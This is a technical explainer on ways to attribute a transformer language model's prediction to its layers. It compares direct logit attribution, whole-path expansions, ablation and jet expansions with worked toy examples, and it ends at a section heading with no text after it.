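# Attributing a language model's output to its transformer layers: the layer's own output vector versus whole paths from the input

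## How a transformer's layers build up its output

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It turns the text so far into vectors (lists of numbers), passes them through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Researchers often want to know how much one layer contributed to a prediction. This question has more than one reasonable meaning, because a layer adds its own vector to the output and also provides input to later layers. Some attribution methods credit a layer with the vector it added, while others trace the computation back to the input and credit the layer with whatever passed through it.

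### One prediction, step by step

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" as an example of factual recall. A model with the fact stored in its weights should continue with "baseball".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, called its embedding. Older models also add a vector that encodes the token's position. Most recent models instead encode position later, inside the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). In these models, the vector at the last position starts out as only the embedding of "of". It contains no information about Wagner or sport, so the layers must add everything that favours "baseball".

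That running vector, one per token position, is the residual stream. It contains hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it.

A layer consists of two sublayers, an attention block and then a feed-forward block, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"). Write $h_l$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, so that $h_0$ stands for the embeddings and $h_L$ for the stream after the last of $L$ layers. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ computes

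$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat h_l = h_l + a_l,$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + m_l.$$

Engineers call this arrangement pre-normalization because the normalization applies to the copy each sublayer takes in, not to the stream itself. The stream therefore changes only by addition. At each token position, layer $l$ adds the layer output vector, $a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$.

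Norm keeps the numbers in a workable range. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size $\sigma$ and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Since $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, the scaling of any one sublayer's contribution depends on what all the others have added. This complicates dividing the output into shares, and the usual remedy is frozen normalization, which treats $\sigma$ as a constant fixed at its value in the original run.

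Attention moves information between positions. An attention sublayer contains several heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs simply add up. For each position $t$, a head compares a query vector computed there with a key vector computed at each position $s$ up to and including $t$. (A decoder-only model, the kind at issue throughout, never lets a position draw on later ones.) A softmax, which converts any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, turns these comparisons into attention weights $\alpha_{ts}$. The head then adds to position $t$ the vector

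$$\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, \mathrm{Norm}(h_l[s])\, W_V W_O ,$$

where $h_l[s]$ is the stream at position $s$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The weights settle where the information comes from, and the matrices settle what gets copied. No other step carries anything from one position to another, so if "Wagner" is to influence what follows "of", some attention head has to bring it over.

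The MLP works on each position separately. In its plain form it computes

$$m_l = \phi(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l) W_{\mathrm{in}})\, W_{\mathrm{out}},$$

with $\phi$ a simple nonlinear function that acts on each intermediate number, or neuron. Many current models use a gated variant with one more matrix, which changes the formula but not the role: vector in, vector out, add the result to the stream.

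After the last layer comes a final normalization and one more matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, with a column $u_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The raw score, or logit, of token $v$ is

$$\mathrm{logit}_v = \mathrm{Norm}(h_L) \cdot u_v ,$$

taken at the last position, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities exactly as they were. A layer that raised all of them by five would look busy and change nothing. For this reason McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary before they measure anything, and other researchers compare the right answer with a particular wrong one.

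### Three things "the effect of a layer" can mean

Suppose someone asks how much layer 12 had to do with "baseball". They might want to know any of the following.

- How much does the vector that layer 12 added at the last position, taken as it stands, raise the logit of "baseball"?
- How much would that logit change if layer 12 had added nothing and the later layers had run on what was left?
- How much of the logit's dependence on the input tokens runs through layer 12?

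A toy model with two layers shows how these differ, although they sound almost interchangeable. Its stream is a single number, with no separate normalization, and the logit is the stream's final value. The embedding is 1. Layer A triples its input and adds the result to the stream. Layer B doubles any input of 2 or more but quadruples a smaller one, roughly as a normalization step magnifies a small vector more than a large one.

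In the normal run, A adds 3, which brings the stream to 4, and B adds 8, for a logit of 12. Without A, B receives only 1 and adds 4, so the logit is 5, a drop of 7. Without B, the logit is 4, a drop of 8.

With B's multiplier fixed at 2, as in the normal run, the original embedding of 1 reaches the output by four paths: straight through (1), through A alone (3), through B alone (2), and through A and then B (6). These again add up to 12. The paths through A total 9, and those through B total 8.

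| | Its own vector | Loss if removed | Paths through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Layer B | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Layer A contributes less than half as much as layer B when measured by its own output vector, but more than B when measured by whole paths from the input. Both results are correct because they measure different things about the same 12 units of logit. B gets 8 in every column because no layer comes after it.

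Per-vector attribution, in the left-hand column, credits a layer with what its own output vector contributes, regardless of which earlier vectors went into it. The standard example is direct logit attribution, which multiplies a layer's output vector by the unembedding, with the final normalization frozen. Per-vector attribution needs only one run of the model, and the shares of the embedding and the layers add up to the logit with nothing counted twice (1 + 3 + 8 in the toy example). Its drawback is that B gets credit for all 8 of its units, even though 6 of them exist only because A had already tripled the input.

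The right-hand column covers whole-pathway attribution, which traces credit along every path back to the input embeddings, so a layer is credited through the paths that run through it. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) passes credit backward from the logit, component by component, until all of it reaches the input tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), named after its method, instead sends the chosen token's unembedding vector backward through the network.

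Either way, we have to choose how to treat the nonlinear parts. Methods usually hold quantities such as attention weights and neuron activations at their values from the original run, just as we held B's multiplier at 2 in the toy example. Some methods also assign credit to the computation that set those values, and then need a rule for dividing it. Chen and colleagues point out that within one older family of such methods, different rules give different scores, and there is no agreed way to tell which is right. Layer credits also overlap here, since the path through A and B counts towards both.

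The middle column comes from ablation, which belongs to neither family. Ablation replaces a component's output and runs the rest of the model to see what changes. The replacement may be zero, an average over many texts, or the value the component took on a different input, and the choice affects what the experiment can detect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt about the capital of France that receives internal values from a prompt about the capital of Italy. Because both prompts call for a city, the swap can show which components matter for "Paris" rather than "Rome", but not which ones make the answer a city.

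McGrath and colleagues also describe ablation in transformers using terms from causal inference. The total effect of altering a layer's vector is the change in the output when everything downstream can respond. Removing A from the toy has a total effect of −7. The direct effect is the change when every later layer keeps its output from the original run. B still adds 8, so the logit falls by 3. The indirect effect is the change that passes through later layers. It is measured by keeping A's 3 but having B add the 4 it would have added without A, so the logit falls by 4. The direct and indirect effects sum exactly to the total in the toy, but they may not in a real transformer, because the final normalization rescales the whole stream when any part of it changes.

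Per-vector attribution, in its logit form, therefore measures the direct effect, with the sign reversed if the imagined change is removal. Whole-pathway attribution also includes indirect routes, but it is not the same as the total effect. It divides up the computation that took place, whereas ablation runs a new one in which B may use a different multiplier. This is why A scores 9 in one column and 7 in the other.

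Token positions make the contrast clearer. A vector that layer 12 adds at "Wagner" has no direct effect on the prediction after "of", because the unembedding for that prediction applies only to the last position. Jantsch and colleagues make the same point about the embeddings, which at earlier positions can influence the prediction only through later layers. A per-vector score computed at the last position is therefore zero for anything a layer adds at other positions, even if the answer depends on it.

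### Why the choice matters in practice

People mostly want layer attributions for practical uses. Zhang and colleagues, who survey more than 200 papers, treat locating the components behind a behaviour as a diagnosis to make before trying to steer or improve a model. Sharkey and colleagues list the field's goals as including monitoring AI systems for dangerous cognition and modifying their internal mechanisms. They also doubt that layers are the right unit, because work that edits individual layers suggests to them that layers are too coarse to divide a network cleanly. But layers are easy to identify, and many methods still produce one score per layer.

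Suppose someone wants to change what a model says about Honus Wagner, and that an early MLP retrieves the fact at the position of "Wagner" and a late attention head copies it to the end of the prompt. Direct logit attribution at the last position will assign a contribution to the late head but none to the early MLP. Ablation may well show that both matter. Someone who relies on direct logit attribution will therefore edit the head that copies the fact and leave the stored fact unchanged.

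In pruning, which means deleting layers to make a model smaller and cheaper, the choice of measure determines which layers are deleted. *PCC* (2026), a paper on this technique, names two widely used criteria. One is the cosine distance between a layer's input and its output, which is low when the angle between the two vectors is small. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses a score of this type to pick attention layers for removal, starting with those whose input and output are most alike. The other criterion is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. Each layer is scored by how much the model's perplexity rises when that layer is deleted.

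In the terms above, the cosine criterion is a per-vector measure that does not use the logits, while the perplexity criterion measures a total effect. A small change in the stream's direction could matter a great deal if later layers respond strongly to it, and a large change could be irrelevant to the output. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the cosine measure misrepresents which layers matter and proposes measuring the effect on accuracy instead. Measuring accuracy still requires choosing how to test the pruned model. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) compares tests that score the likelihood of given answers with tests that make the model generate its own, to see whether they identify the same layers as important.

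Csordás and colleagues ask whether deep models need their depth. Later layers might build new computations on the results of earlier ones, or merely spread the same kind of work over more steps. The answer matters for model design because each extra layer requires more computation. However, the measures used to study this question do not treat early and late layers alike. A layer near the bottom of the stack can affect the prediction through dozens of later layers. The last layer has none after it, so it affects the current prediction only directly, and whatever it adds at earlier positions cannot reach that prediction.

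## Exact sums over layer vectors and over paths

Once we freeze the final normalization, the layer equations give the per-vector sum. If we then write each vector in terms of its inputs, and repeat this back to the embeddings, we get a sum over paths.

### One term for each sublayer

Adding up the updates of all $L$ layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_l (a_l + m_l).$$

We can fold the final RMSNorm into the unembedding. Write $g$ for its vector of learned constants and let $\tilde u_v = (g \odot u_v)/\sigma$, where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate and $\sigma$ has the value it took in this run. Then

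$$\mathrm{logit}_v = h_0 \cdot \tilde u_v + \sum_l a_l \cdot \tilde u_v + \sum_l m_l \cdot \tilde u_v ,$$

with every vector taken at the last position. These are the terms that direct logit attribution reports.

For a model with $L$ layers, the sum has $2L + 1$ terms, or 193 for GPT-3. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the same sum with a separate term for each attention head. Each MLP neuron could also have its own term, because an MLP's output is a sum of one vector per neuron. LayerNorm changes little, because its mean subtraction is a fixed linear operation and its learned bias adds to the logit a constant that belongs to no layer.

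This sum is exact because $\sigma$ is the value the model used. Freezing $\sigma$ matters when a term is read as a prediction of what would happen without that vector, since removing the vector can change $\sigma$. For example, a stream has two coordinates, with an embedding of (3, 0), a single layer that adds (0, 4), and an unembedding column of (1, 0). The layer's term is 0, but removing the layer lowers $\sigma$ from 3.54 to 2.12, which raises the logit from 0.85 to 1.41. With $\sigma$ frozen, removing the layer doesn't change the logit.

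### One term for each path

The second sum needs a strong assumption, which is that every layer is linear. Let a block be any unit that reads the stream and adds to it, either a sublayer or a whole layer, and number the blocks from 1 to $n$. Let $h_0$ hold the embeddings of all positions end to end in one long row vector, so that a matrix can move information between positions as well as transform it. Block $i$ reads $h_{i-1}$ and adds $h_{i-1}A_i$. Any frozen normalization is just a scale factor inside $A_i$. Then

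$$h_n = h_0\,(I + A_1)(I + A_2)\cdots(I + A_n),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Multiplying out the brackets for two blocks gives

$$h_2 = h_0 + h_0A_1 + h_0A_2 + h_0A_1A_2 .$$

Each term takes one item from every bracket. Taking $I$ means skipping the block, and taking $A_i$ means passing through it. With two choices at each of $n$ blocks, there are $2^n$ terms, each a path that starts at the input embeddings.

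A prompt of two tokens, A followed by B, is enough to compare the two sums. Each token's embedding is the number 1. Layer 1 adds twice A's value to the residual stream at B's position, as an attention head might. Layer 2 adds −0.5 times the stream's current value at that position. The stream at B's position starts at 1, rises to 3 after layer 1, and falls to 1.5 after layer 2. The output is this final value, 1.5.

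In the sum over layer vectors, B's embedding contributes 1, layer 1 contributes 2 and layer 2 contributes −1.5. To get the sum over paths, we split layer 2's contribution by the sources of its input. That input was 3, with 1 from B and 2 from A through layer 1, so the −1.5 splits into −0.5 from B and −1 from A.

| Path | Starts at | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | B | 1 |
| Through layer 1 only | A | 2 |
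| Through layer 2 only | B | −0.5 |
| Through layer 1, then layer 2 | A | −1 |

The four paths also add up to 1.5. Paths starting at token A total 1, and paths starting at token B total 0.5. The per-vector sum does not contain this split, because layer 2's single number combines both tokens.

If we remove layer 1, the stream stays at 1, layer 2 writes −0.5, and the output is 0.5. The output falls by 1, although layer 1's own vector contributed 2. The paths through layer 1 sum to 2 − 1 = 1, which matches the fall, because they include layer 2's cancellation of half of layer 1's contribution.

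Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, splits the logits into the direct effect of one attention head and a second term for the computation after it, which he labels the indirect effect. This label is inaccurate because the second term also includes what later layers would have added without that head. In our example, layer 2 adds −1.5, of which −1 is due to layer 1 and −0.5 would be there anyway.

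Layer 2's behaviour in the example is plausible. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and heads clear space in the stream by reading information and writing its negative. For instance, they found MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

### How the two sums fit together

Both views start from the same vector. If the column $u$ turns the final stream into the output, block $i$'s own vector contributes

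$$h_{i-1}A_i\,u ,$$

while the paths through block $i$ add up to

$$h_{i-1}A_i\,(I + A_{i+1})\cdots(I + A_n)\,u .$$

The extra brackets represent the later blocks' effect on the vector. Layer 2 is the last block and has no brackets after it, so both methods give it a score of −1.5.

The second formula also shows why the path total matched the removal of layer 1. Removing block $i$ sets $A_i$ to zero, which deletes exactly the terms that contain $A_i$. So in a linear network, the paths through a layer always add up to the change caused by removing it, with the sign reversed.

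Per-vector attribution groups paths by the last layer they pass through. Layer 2's −1.5 is the sum of the contributions from the two paths that end with layer 2, and layer 1's 2 is the contribution from the one path that ends with layer 1. Each path has exactly one last layer, or none if it runs straight from the embedding, so no path is counted twice. Grouping by starting token also avoids double counting, because each path has exactly one starting token.

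The totals for the paths through each layer don't generally add up to the output, because a path can pass through several layers. Layer 1's paths total 1 and layer 2's total −1.5. Adding B's direct path, worth 1, gives 0.5, but the output is 1.5. The path through both layers, worth −1, has been counted twice, and in a deeper network a path through 30 blocks would be counted 30 times.

One fix is to divide each path's value equally among the blocks on it. Layer 1 then gets 1.5 and layer 2 gets −1, and together with the direct path these again add up to the output, 1.5. In a linear network this equal split equals the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory for sharing a joint result. However, layer 1's score no longer equals the change from removing it, which was 1. No set of scores can have both properties here, because the removal effects do not add up to the output.

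The number of paths doubles with each sublayer. GPT-3 has 192 sublayers and so about $6 \times 10^{57}$ paths, even without counting the heads in each attention sublayer as separate routes. We can compute a layer's total without listing them by carrying $u$ backward through the later brackets one at a time and multiplying the result by the layer's vector.

### The path expansion of attention-only transformers

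Elhage and colleagues applied this algebra to small trained transformers with one or two attention layers and no MLPs. Attention is not linear, because the attention weights depend on the tokens. So they imagine running the model twice, recording the attention weights in the first run and fixing them at those values in the second. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and multiplying out the layers gives a sum over paths.

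Write $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_{OV}^h$ for the product $W_V W_O$ of head $h$. A two-layer model then has three kinds of path:

- The direct path, $W_E W_U$, connects the current token to the prediction without passing through any head.
- A path through one head, $W_E W_{OV}^{h} W_U$, carries information from the tokens to which that head attends.
- A path through two heads, $W_E W_{OV}^{h_1} W_{OV}^{h_2} W_U$, carries information that one head moved and a second head moved again.

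With 12 heads in each layer, the sum has 169 terms, made up of 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 paths through two heads. The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can only contribute statistics about adjacent tokens, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". A path through two heads acts like an additional head with its own attention pattern, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Virtual heads had little effect on the loss in the small two-layer model they studied, but the researchers expected larger models to use them more.

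A bigger limitation is that an early head can also influence a later one without passing it any content. The same two-layer models contain induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text and its first half has just appeared again, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and copies what followed it. It does this using the output of a first-layer head, which writes at each position which token came just before. The induction head uses this information to compute its keys, so the first-layer head determines where the induction head attends.

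The expansion of the logits doesn't count this contribution, because it holds the attention weights fixed and the first-layer head mainly helped by setting them. Elhage and colleagues therefore expand the attention scores separately, into paths that lead to the queries and paths that lead to the keys. This second sum explains where the induction head attends, but it is in different units, and there is no obvious way to add its terms to those of the first. A layer that mainly steers later attention could therefore look unimportant in a path sum that holds attention weights fixed.

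Normalization causes a smaller problem. Each normalization step multiplies every path through it by the same scale factor, so it reweights the paths without creating new ones. But these factors vary with the input and differ for paths through different layers. Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes such paths hard to compare.

### Why nonlinear layers have no unique path sum

MLPs are harder to decompose than attention heads. An attention head becomes linear once we fix its attention weights, which we can study separately. In an MLP, the activation function acts on the sum of all incoming contributions, and there are many ways to divide the result among them.

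A neuron with the ReLU activation function outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If it receives 2 from one path and −1 from another, its input and output are both 1. How much of that output should be attributed to each path?

- If we freeze the neuron in its "on" state, it simply passes its inputs along, and the paths get 2 and −1.
- If we add the −1 first, the neuron outputs 0. Adding the 2 then raises the output to 1, so the paths get 1 and 0.
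- If we average over both orders in which the inputs could arrive, the paths get 1.5 and −0.5.

All three splits add up to 1. In a linear network they would have been identical.

Attention raises the same difficulty because a head multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight. Suppose an earlier layer raises a head's attention weight on "Wagner" from 0 to 1, and the head then copies a vector from that position. The head would have copied nothing if either the weight or the vector had been zero. Freezing the weight assigns all the credit to the path that supplied the vector, which is a sensible convention but does not follow from the algebra.

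Freezing every input-dependent part of the computation produces an exact sum, even in large models. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* freezes these parts of attention, normalization and gated activations at their values from one run. The resulting linear system reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. However, each prompt gives a different linear system. The small error also does not show that the credit is assigned correctly, since all three splits of the ReLU neuron were exact too.

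### The unravelled view of residual networks

The path picture is older than its use on transformers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers whose blocks add their outputs to their inputs, as a transformer's sublayers do. Writing $y_0$ for the input and $f_i$ for what block $i$ computes, they expanded a network of three blocks by repeated substitution:

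$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big).$$

The unravelled view treats a residual network as a collection of paths from input to output. Each path has a binary code, with a 1 for every block it enters and a 0 for every block it skips, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. The input to block $i$ combines $2^{i-1}$ paths through the earlier blocks. Deleting a block removes the half of all paths that enter it.

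Veit and colleagues used this to explain why they could delete almost any single block from a trained 54-block network without noticeably hurting its accuracy. In VGG, an older design without skip connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance, because the only path ran through that layer. They also calculated that most paths skip about half the blocks, and that more than 95% of the paths in the 54-block network pass through 19 to 35 blocks. These counts don't measure how much each path matters, and Littwin and Wolf (2016) argue in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* that longer paths gain weight as training proceeds.

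But the equation above has only four terms, the input and one output per block, so it is the per-vector sum again. Getting eight terms would require splitting the sums inside $f_2$ and $f_3$, which we can only do if those functions are linear. A referee made this objection in the published NIPS reviews of *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). Another agreed that the output is not a simple combination of exponentially many models, but pointed out that the gradient does have the form of a sum over exponentially many paths.

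That second observation is correct because of the chain rule. If $D_i$ is the derivative of block $i$ at the point the network reached, the derivative of the whole stack is the product of the factors $(I + D_i)$. This product expands into exactly $2^n$ terms, however nonlinear the blocks are. But those terms describe how the output would respond to a tiny change in the input, and they need not add up to the output itself.

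A third referee questioned whether the number of paths means much. Multiplying out $(1 + x_1)(1 + x_2)\cdots(1 + x_n)$ also gives $2^n$ terms, but this hardly makes the product more complicated. The same referee proposed a simpler explanation for the deletion result, that each block's output is small compared with the sum of all the blocks' outputs. This seems right as far as it goes. We would expect the network to survive a deletion if many paths share the work, but also if the deleted block did very little.

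### Jet expansions

*Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build input-to-output paths when the blocks are nonlinear. A jet is a Taylor polynomial, which approximates a function from its value and derivatives at one chosen base point. A jet of order 0 uses only the value, and a jet of order 1 adds the slope, which gives a straight-line approximation.

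Take a network with two blocks. Let $x_0$ be the embedding and $x_1$ the output of block 1, so block 2 computes $\gamma_2(x_0 + x_1)$. We want one part that belongs to $x_0$ and another that belongs to $x_1$. The method chooses two non-negative weights, $w_0$ and $w_1$, that sum to 1, and treats the output as $w_0$ of one copy plus $w_1$ of a second, identical copy. It then approximates the first copy with a jet based at $x_0$ and the second with a jet based at $x_1$:

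$$\gamma_2(x_0 + x_1) = w_0\, J^k\gamma_2(x_0) + w_1\, J^k\gamma_2(x_1) + \delta .$$

Here $J^k$ denotes a jet of order $k$, evaluated at the true input $x_0 + x_1$, and the remainder $\delta$ is the error left by the two approximations. The stream now has four pieces besides the remainder: $x_0$, $x_1$ and the two parts of block 2's output. Applying the same step to the final normalization and unembedding, with these four pieces as base points, gives four input-to-output paths. Repeating the procedure at every block of a deeper network with $L$ blocks gives $2^L$ paths.

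The equation always balances because $\delta$ is defined as the difference between the two sides, so the size of $\delta$ is what matters. An ordinary Taylor approximation works well close to its base point, but here the base points are the separate parts of a sum, and a part can be far from the full sum. Raising the order therefore does not generally make the remainder vanish, as Chen, Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They present the method as a way of rewriting the computation and do not guarantee the size of the error.

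In our two-token example, layer 2 receives 1 from B and 2 from layer 1, and multiplies their sum by −0.5. With equal weights, jets of order 0 give −0.25 and −0.5, which leaves a remainder of −0.75, half of the layer's output. Jets of order 1 leave no remainder, but they give −0.75 each, while the true path values were −0.5 and −1. This is because the slope term in each jet adds the input missing from its base point, so each jet includes contributions from both sources. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, notes that the method recovers the linear path sum only after one reorganizes the terms.

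For networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, order 1 can be exact with the right weights for the input. With inputs of 2 and −1, putting all the weight on the jet based at 2 gives 2 − 1 = 1, the neuron's true output. The paths then get 1 and 0. If both inputs are positive, every choice of weights is exact, so the user again chooses the split. The 2026 paper lists this lack of uniqueness among its limitations.

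Chen, Xu and colleagues tested how large the remainders are in real language models by comparing the logits from their expansions with the true logits on 100 sentences, using GPT-Neo 2.7B and two sizes of GPT-2. The average cosine similarities mostly fell between 0.85 and 1. These tests expanded only the final decoding step, with the base points set to intermediate streams or to the blocks' own outputs, so they do not show that an expansion all the way back to the embeddings is accurate. Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure, because it ignores overall scale and because a large constant added to every logit can raise it without affecting any probability.

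The authors also follow some short paths all the way from the input, each running from a single token through at most one MLP. They evaluate these paths for the whole vocabulary to see which next tokens each one favours. They expect large remainders, because most of what a model computes lies outside such short paths. The paths can still reflect how the full model behaves. In Llama-2-7B, the path through MLP 6 favours the ending "-ing", and removing that MLP lowered the relevant logits by 14.61. In OLMo-7B, the path through MLP 3 favours the same ending, but removing that MLP lowered the logits by only 0.58. The 2024 version attributes such differences partly to redundancy between components and partly to the many paths left out of the selection.

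## Reading a layer's effect from its own output vector

Before computing the per-vector sum, the researcher has to choose which token's score to explain and how to treat the final normalization. Either choice can change which layer ranks highest.

### Choosing the target

The simplest target is the logit of the correct token. The alternatives mentioned earlier, which ignore a rise in every logit at once, are the centred logit (measured from the vocabulary average) and the logit difference (measured from one rival token). For a layer output vector $x$, with the scale left out, the three scores are

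$$x \cdot u_A, \qquad x \cdot (u_A - \bar u), \qquad x \cdot (u_A - u_B),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average column of the unembedding. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, write all such targets as weighted sums of logits. When the weights add up to zero, as they do in the second and third, anything that all the columns share cancels.

These two targets can still give different results. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of every sport and nothing to any other token. It contributes almost 3 to the centred logit of "baseball", but nothing to the difference between the logits of "baseball" and "tennis". In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found heads much like this in Pythia-2.8b. These heads raise the logits of many sports or many countries, whatever the subject of the prompt. The paper criticizes earlier work on a name-completion task for comparing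 one name with another, because that comparison can explain how the model picks the right name but not how it comes to predict a name at all.

A logit difference also doesn't show which of the two logits changed. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports both logit-difference and single-logit readings for GPT-2 small, on prompts where the model gets the third letter of an acronym wrong. Projecting the heads' outputs onto a logit-difference direction identified head 10 of layer 10 as the main source of the errors. Projecting that head's output onto each capital letter's direction then showed how much it contributed to each letter's logit.

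In some models, the layer terms don't add up to the final logits. After the unembedding, Gemma-4 applies a softcap, a nonlinear function that limits how large a logit can get, so the terms add up to the logits before the cap. He et al. left the Gemma-4 models out of one of their comparisons for this reason.

### Three ways to treat the final normalization

Direct logit attribution as defined so far uses frozen normalization. Some researchers instead recompute the scale after removing or replacing the vector, and some formulas normalize the vector on its own, as though it were the whole stream.

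Suppose the final stream is (3, 4), the unembedding column is (1, 0) and the learned constants are 1. The stream's root-mean-square size is 3.54, so the logit is 0.849. One layer wrote (0.3, 0), and everything else adds up to (2.7, 4). The score in the middle column is how far the logit falls when we remove the layer's vector and recompute the scale.

| Vector | Frozen | Recomputed | Normalized alone |
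|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 0.085 | 0.057 | 1.414 |
| (2.7, 4) | 0.764 | −0.566 | 0.791 |

Only the frozen scores add up to the logit. The recomputed score for (2.7, 4) is negative, although this vector supplies 90% of the logit. Without it, the stream is (0.3, 0), which normalization scales up to the same length as any other stream, so the logit rises to 1.414. When we normalize each vector alone, the small one scores higher than the large one, because normalization rescales both to the same length.

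The example is extreme because it has only two vectors. In a deep model, one layer's vector is usually a small part of the final stream, so removing it barely changes the scale and the first two treatments give similar answers. They can differ a lot for a layer that writes an unusually long vector. By contrast, normalizing the vector alone always discards its length, so the result can show which tokens a layer favours most but not which of two layers contributed more.

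A published formula may not match the calculation behind it. Chughtai and colleagues' formula for direct logit attribution applies LayerNorm to a head's output alone. But they also remark that the norm of the accumulated residual stream affects their scores, which could only happen if the LayerNorm scale came from the stream. They therefore probably used the frozen scale in their calculations.

### Norm and cosine

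Two other per-vector measures don't use the unembedding. The relative norm, $r = \|x\| / \|h_l\|$, is the length of the layer's vector $x$ divided by the length of the stream $h_l$ it is added to. The cosine, $c$, compares the directions of $x$ and $h_l$. Csordás and colleagues applied both measures to every layer of Llama 3.1.

The norm of a layer's output vector measures how much the layer changed the residual stream, but not whether the change helped the prediction. A vector that raises the logit of "baseball" by 5 has the same norm as its exact negative, which lowers that logit by 5. A vector of the same length can also have no effect on the logit at all.

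A positive cosine means the layer strengthened the stream's current direction, a negative cosine means it partly cancelled that direction, and a cosine near zero means it mostly added something in a new direction. Cancelling part of the stream might help or hurt "baseball", depending on what the layer cancelled.

The pruning scores described earlier use a different cosine, between the layer's input and its output. It depends on both of the measures above:

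$$\cos(h_l, h_{l+1}) = \frac{1 + rc}{\sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}} .$$

If a layer adds a vector half as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after the layer is 0.89. If the vector instead points directly along the stream or against it, the similarity is 1, the same as for a layer that adds nothing. Yet adding the opposing vector halves the stream's length. This doesn't change the next sublayer's input, which is normalized, but it makes that sublayer's output a larger share of the stream.

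The residual stream's norm changes a great deal with depth. In 2023 measurements of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the norm grew by about 4.5% a layer between layers 5 and 41, an almost fivefold increase. A vector with 10% of the stream's norm at layer 5 would therefore have the same size as only about 2% of the stream's norm at layer 41. Several other models also had long stretches of steady growth, although in some the norm fell in places.

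So two vectors of the same length don't have the same influence on later sublayers. The one written at layer 41 turns the stream by a much smaller angle, and later sublayers can respond only to the angle. A plot of raw norms can therefore make late layers look more influential than they are, because late layers need longer vectors to turn the stream as far as earlier layers did.

Direct logit attribution treats an early layer's output vector and a late layer's equally. Both are still in the residual stream at the end, unless something cancels them, and the final normalization divides both by the same $\sigma$. The early vector's only advantage is that it influences the layers in between, which is an indirect effect.

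Growth in the stream's norm is also a poor guide to how much each layer writes. A layer that lengthens the stream by 4.5% might have added a vector 4.5% as long as the stream and pointing the same way, or one about 30% as long at right angles to it.

### Splitting a head's score by source token

An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its direct logit attribution splits into one term for each position:

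$$\alpha_{ts}\, \mathrm{Norm}(h_l[s])\, W_V W_O \cdot \tilde u_v .$$

With the final scale frozen, these terms add up exactly to the head's score. Chughtai and colleagues used this split to study factual recall on 106 prompts such as "Fact: Tom Brady plays the sport of". For each prompt, they compared the part of a head's score that came from the subject ("Tom Brady") with the part that came from the relation ("plays the sport of").

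Of the ten heads with the largest scores on each prompt, about 37% drew mainly on the subject, at least ten times as much as on the relation, and 33% drew mainly on the relation. The other 30% drew substantially on both, which an unsplit score cannot show. Some of the subject heads responded to the subject even when the question was about something else. For example, one still raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the question was about his country.

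The split traces the head's output back one step, to the positions the head read from, rather than all the way to the input tokens. By the time a late head reads the vector at "sport", earlier heads may have written information about Tom Brady there, and the split would credit that information to the relation. This seems to have happened in Pythia. The part that mixed heads drew from the relation often favoured the correct answer over other answers of the same kind, which Chughtai and colleagues attribute to subject information that had moved onto the relation tokens. They warn that the method may mislead on longer prompts, where models have more room to move information around. Whole-pathway attribution would also split $h_l[s]$ into its own sources, continuing back until it reached the embeddings.

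### Last writer and source in an in-context-learning circuit

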